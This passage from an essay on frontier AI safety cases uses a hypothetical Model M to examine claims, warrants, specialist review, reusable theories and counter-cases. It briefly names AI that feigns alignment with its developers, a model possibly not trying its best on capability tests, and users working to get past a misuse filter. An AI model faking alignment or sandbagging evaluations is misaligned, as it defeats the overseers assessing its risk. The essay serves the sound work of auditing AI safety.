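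Strigini and his colleagues tried to make this reasoning explicit with Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of one statement depends on others. He found small ones useful for clarifying an argument and finding mistakes in it. But people misunderstood diagrams that looked easy, built models too complicated for them to check, and could be influenced by results they knew to be untrustworthy. Managers may also become more confident in an estimate than the engineers who made it. This seems a particular danger with the Model M argument, where the board could easily see a figure such as 94% support for C0 without seeing the invented inputs behind it.

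He also suggests using parts of the evidence to build separate arguments for the same claim. Each may be no stronger than before, but a hidden flaw in one need not invalidate the others. The developer of Model M hoped C1 and C2 would provide this protection, but both turned out to depend on A1.

### What safety engineers say about frontier AI cases

In their March 2026 critique, Feakins and colleagues argue that the success of safety cases in places such as nuclear plants gives no support to a frontier AI safety case that leaves out the methods used there. That success is the usual justification for AI safety cases. Their main example of an omission is the habit, described in the first section, of arguing only about deployment. Habli, one of the three, had earlier dismissed the complaint that safety cases come only at the end of development, but the critique suggests that the complaint is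 often fair for AI.

They want the argument to come out of a longer process in which developers identify hazards, try to remove them, reduce those that remain, and record who accepts the remaining risk. British safety law requires companies to reduce risks until doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This rule is hard to apply if the possible harm is human extinction because, as Feakins and colleagues point out, even a tiny chance of unlimited harm seems infinitely serious. Someone has to decide how much to spend on reducing that chance, and drawing the argument more clearly doesn't help with the decision.

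Their GSN example also illustrates the problem of completeness. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and the argument covers two dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. They present these as examples, not a full list, but a reader new to AI who saw only the diagram might not notice that cyberattacks are missing.

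### Dividing the work between outsiders and specialists

One sensible response to these limits is to give non-specialists only the work they can do. For Model M, the director would check the form, find the cruxes and send a short list of warrants to people who can assess them. A security specialist might then certify W1, the warrant that a model with the skill would have solved more than 2 of the tasks. That claim is much narrower than the claim that the system is safe, so it is easier to tell later whether the specialist was wrong.

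The director still has to choose the specialist. Strigini would trust an expert's judgement only if an explicit argument supported it, based for example on relevant experience and a record of accurate judgements in similar circumstances. He says that safety cases rarely include such arguments, and doubts that many would survive scrutiny. For W1, the director could ask candidates to predict how ten models of known ability will score on the tasks, and compare the predictions with the results. The director can do this without understanding the tasks. But someone who predicts test scores well may know little about how novices carry out real attacks, and there may be too few known cases for anyone to have built up a record.

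Dividing responsibility can also leave premises unchecked. If one specialist certifies the tests and another the filter, each may assume that somebody else has checked A1. The director should therefore keep a list of every premise and who has certified it, and treat any premise without a name as unsupported.

### Reusing reviewed theories

Finding a trustworthy specialist for every warrant in every safety case would be expensive. Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 lets authors reuse "theories", general accounts of why a certain kind of evidence supports a certain kind of claim. Experts review each theory and the objections to it once. Authors who use the theory then have to show only that its conditions hold in their case. A theory of proxy tasks, for example, might require that testers gave the model ordinary hacking tools and several attempts, and that models known to have the skill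 scored well. A director could check most of those conditions against the test report.

But the list of conditions can be incomplete too. Haddon-Cave complained that authors wrote safety cases for old military aircraft as if the aircraft were still as designed, ignoring deterioration. The original reasoning might have been right for a new aircraft. Similarly, a theory that experts reviewed for models answering questions in a chat window may not fit a model that can work on a problem for days. If nobody listed task length as a condition, the new safety case would satisfy every listed condition and still be wrong.

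A mistake in a theory also affects every safety case that uses it. After the prover-estimator theorem was corrected, anyone who had relied on the earlier version would have had to check whether their argument still worked. Reuse does make those arguments easy to find if authors record which version they used.

### Commissioning a counter-case

A company can also pay someone to argue that its safety case fails. Kelly observed that organisations too often lack people who can challenge a safety case, even when they have people who can write one. A critic who must write a counter-case has a reason to look for missing hazards and unfavourable test results, which a reviewer following the developer's diagram may never consider. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case found their counter-examples, such as the CrowdStrike outage, outside the document.

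A counter-case can also be biased, since the critic who writes it is looking for evidence of failure. This matters less if the director treats the counter-case as a list of questions rather than a verdict. Bias is a more serious problem if the critic depends on the developer for future work or sees only the records the developer chooses to share.

Obfuscated arguments pose a harder problem, because an honest critic may be sure that the developer's argument is wrong but unable to say where. A dishonest critic can claim the same about a sound argument. The director needs a rule for cases where neither side can find a specific mistake. Prover-estimator debate favours the critic in such cases, which reduces the risk of accepting a dangerous system but means rejecting some safe ones. The director should choose the rule before reading the counter-case, when they are less tempted to pick whichever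 one allows the release.

### What remains open about Model M

Even with all this help, the director would have several questions that no check of form can answer:

| Question | What would help answer it | What would still be uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the developer test the deployed versions? (A1) | An auditor compares the test and deployment records | Whether the records are complete and genuine |
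| Would a skilled model have solved more than 2 tasks? (W1) | Models known to have the skill attempt them | Whether M was trying its best |
| Do real attackers' requests resemble the test requests? (W2) | Specialists compare them with requests from past misuse | Whether attackers will change their wording to avoid the filter |
| Can M coach a novice through an attack it can't carry out? (W4) | Novices attempt practice attacks with and without M | Whether the practice attacks resemble real ones |
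| How much can a persistent novice get past the filter? (W5) | Testers spend weeks trying | Whether someone else would try longer or think of a better trick |

The trial with novices would come closest to measuring what C0 is about, but it would need many participants. If 10% of novices could complete the practice attack without M, the researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20% with M, at the usual 5% significance level. The result would apply only to the practice attack, so a security specialist would still have to judge how closely that resembled an attack on a power grid.

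No experiment can establish W3, the claim that a rise of less than 10 percentage points is not substantial help. If 100 users of product P want to attack a power grid, a rise of 9 points could mean nine more successful attacks. A minister could reasonably reject the developer's definition of substantial help even if the developer meets it.

C0 is also only about novices. Its truth does not depend on whether M saves an experienced attacker a month of work, or whether someone steals the model and runs it without the filter. Whoever accepts the safety case has to decide whether the developer should have covered those people too.
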